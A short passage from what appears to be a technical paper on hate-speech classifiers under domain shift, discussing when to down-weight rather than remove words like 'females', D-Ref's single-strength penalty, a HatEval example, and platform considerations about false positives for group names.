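Suppose 80% of source posts containing "females" are hateful, compared with 40% in a target where only 10% of all posts are hateful. The source model relies on the word too heavily, but the word is still useful because target posts containing it are four times as likely to be hateful as the average target post. It would be better to reduce the word's weight than to remove it. Training on target labels can make this adjustment for each word separately. D-Ref's penalty uses one strength, λ, for the whole list, which may include words such as "kill" and "genocide" that are still useful in context. By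 contrast, HatEval's test tweets containing "build the wall" were hateful slightly less often than the average test tweet, so a model for those tweets would lose little by ignoring the phrase.

The decision doesn't have to depend on accuracy alone. A platform may decide that the name of a group should never count towards hate, even if it helps prediction, because the resulting false positives affect people who write about that group. How long the model will stay in use also matters, because an unstable word's relation to hate may change again. A platform that keeps such a word should recheck that relation on newly labelled posts.
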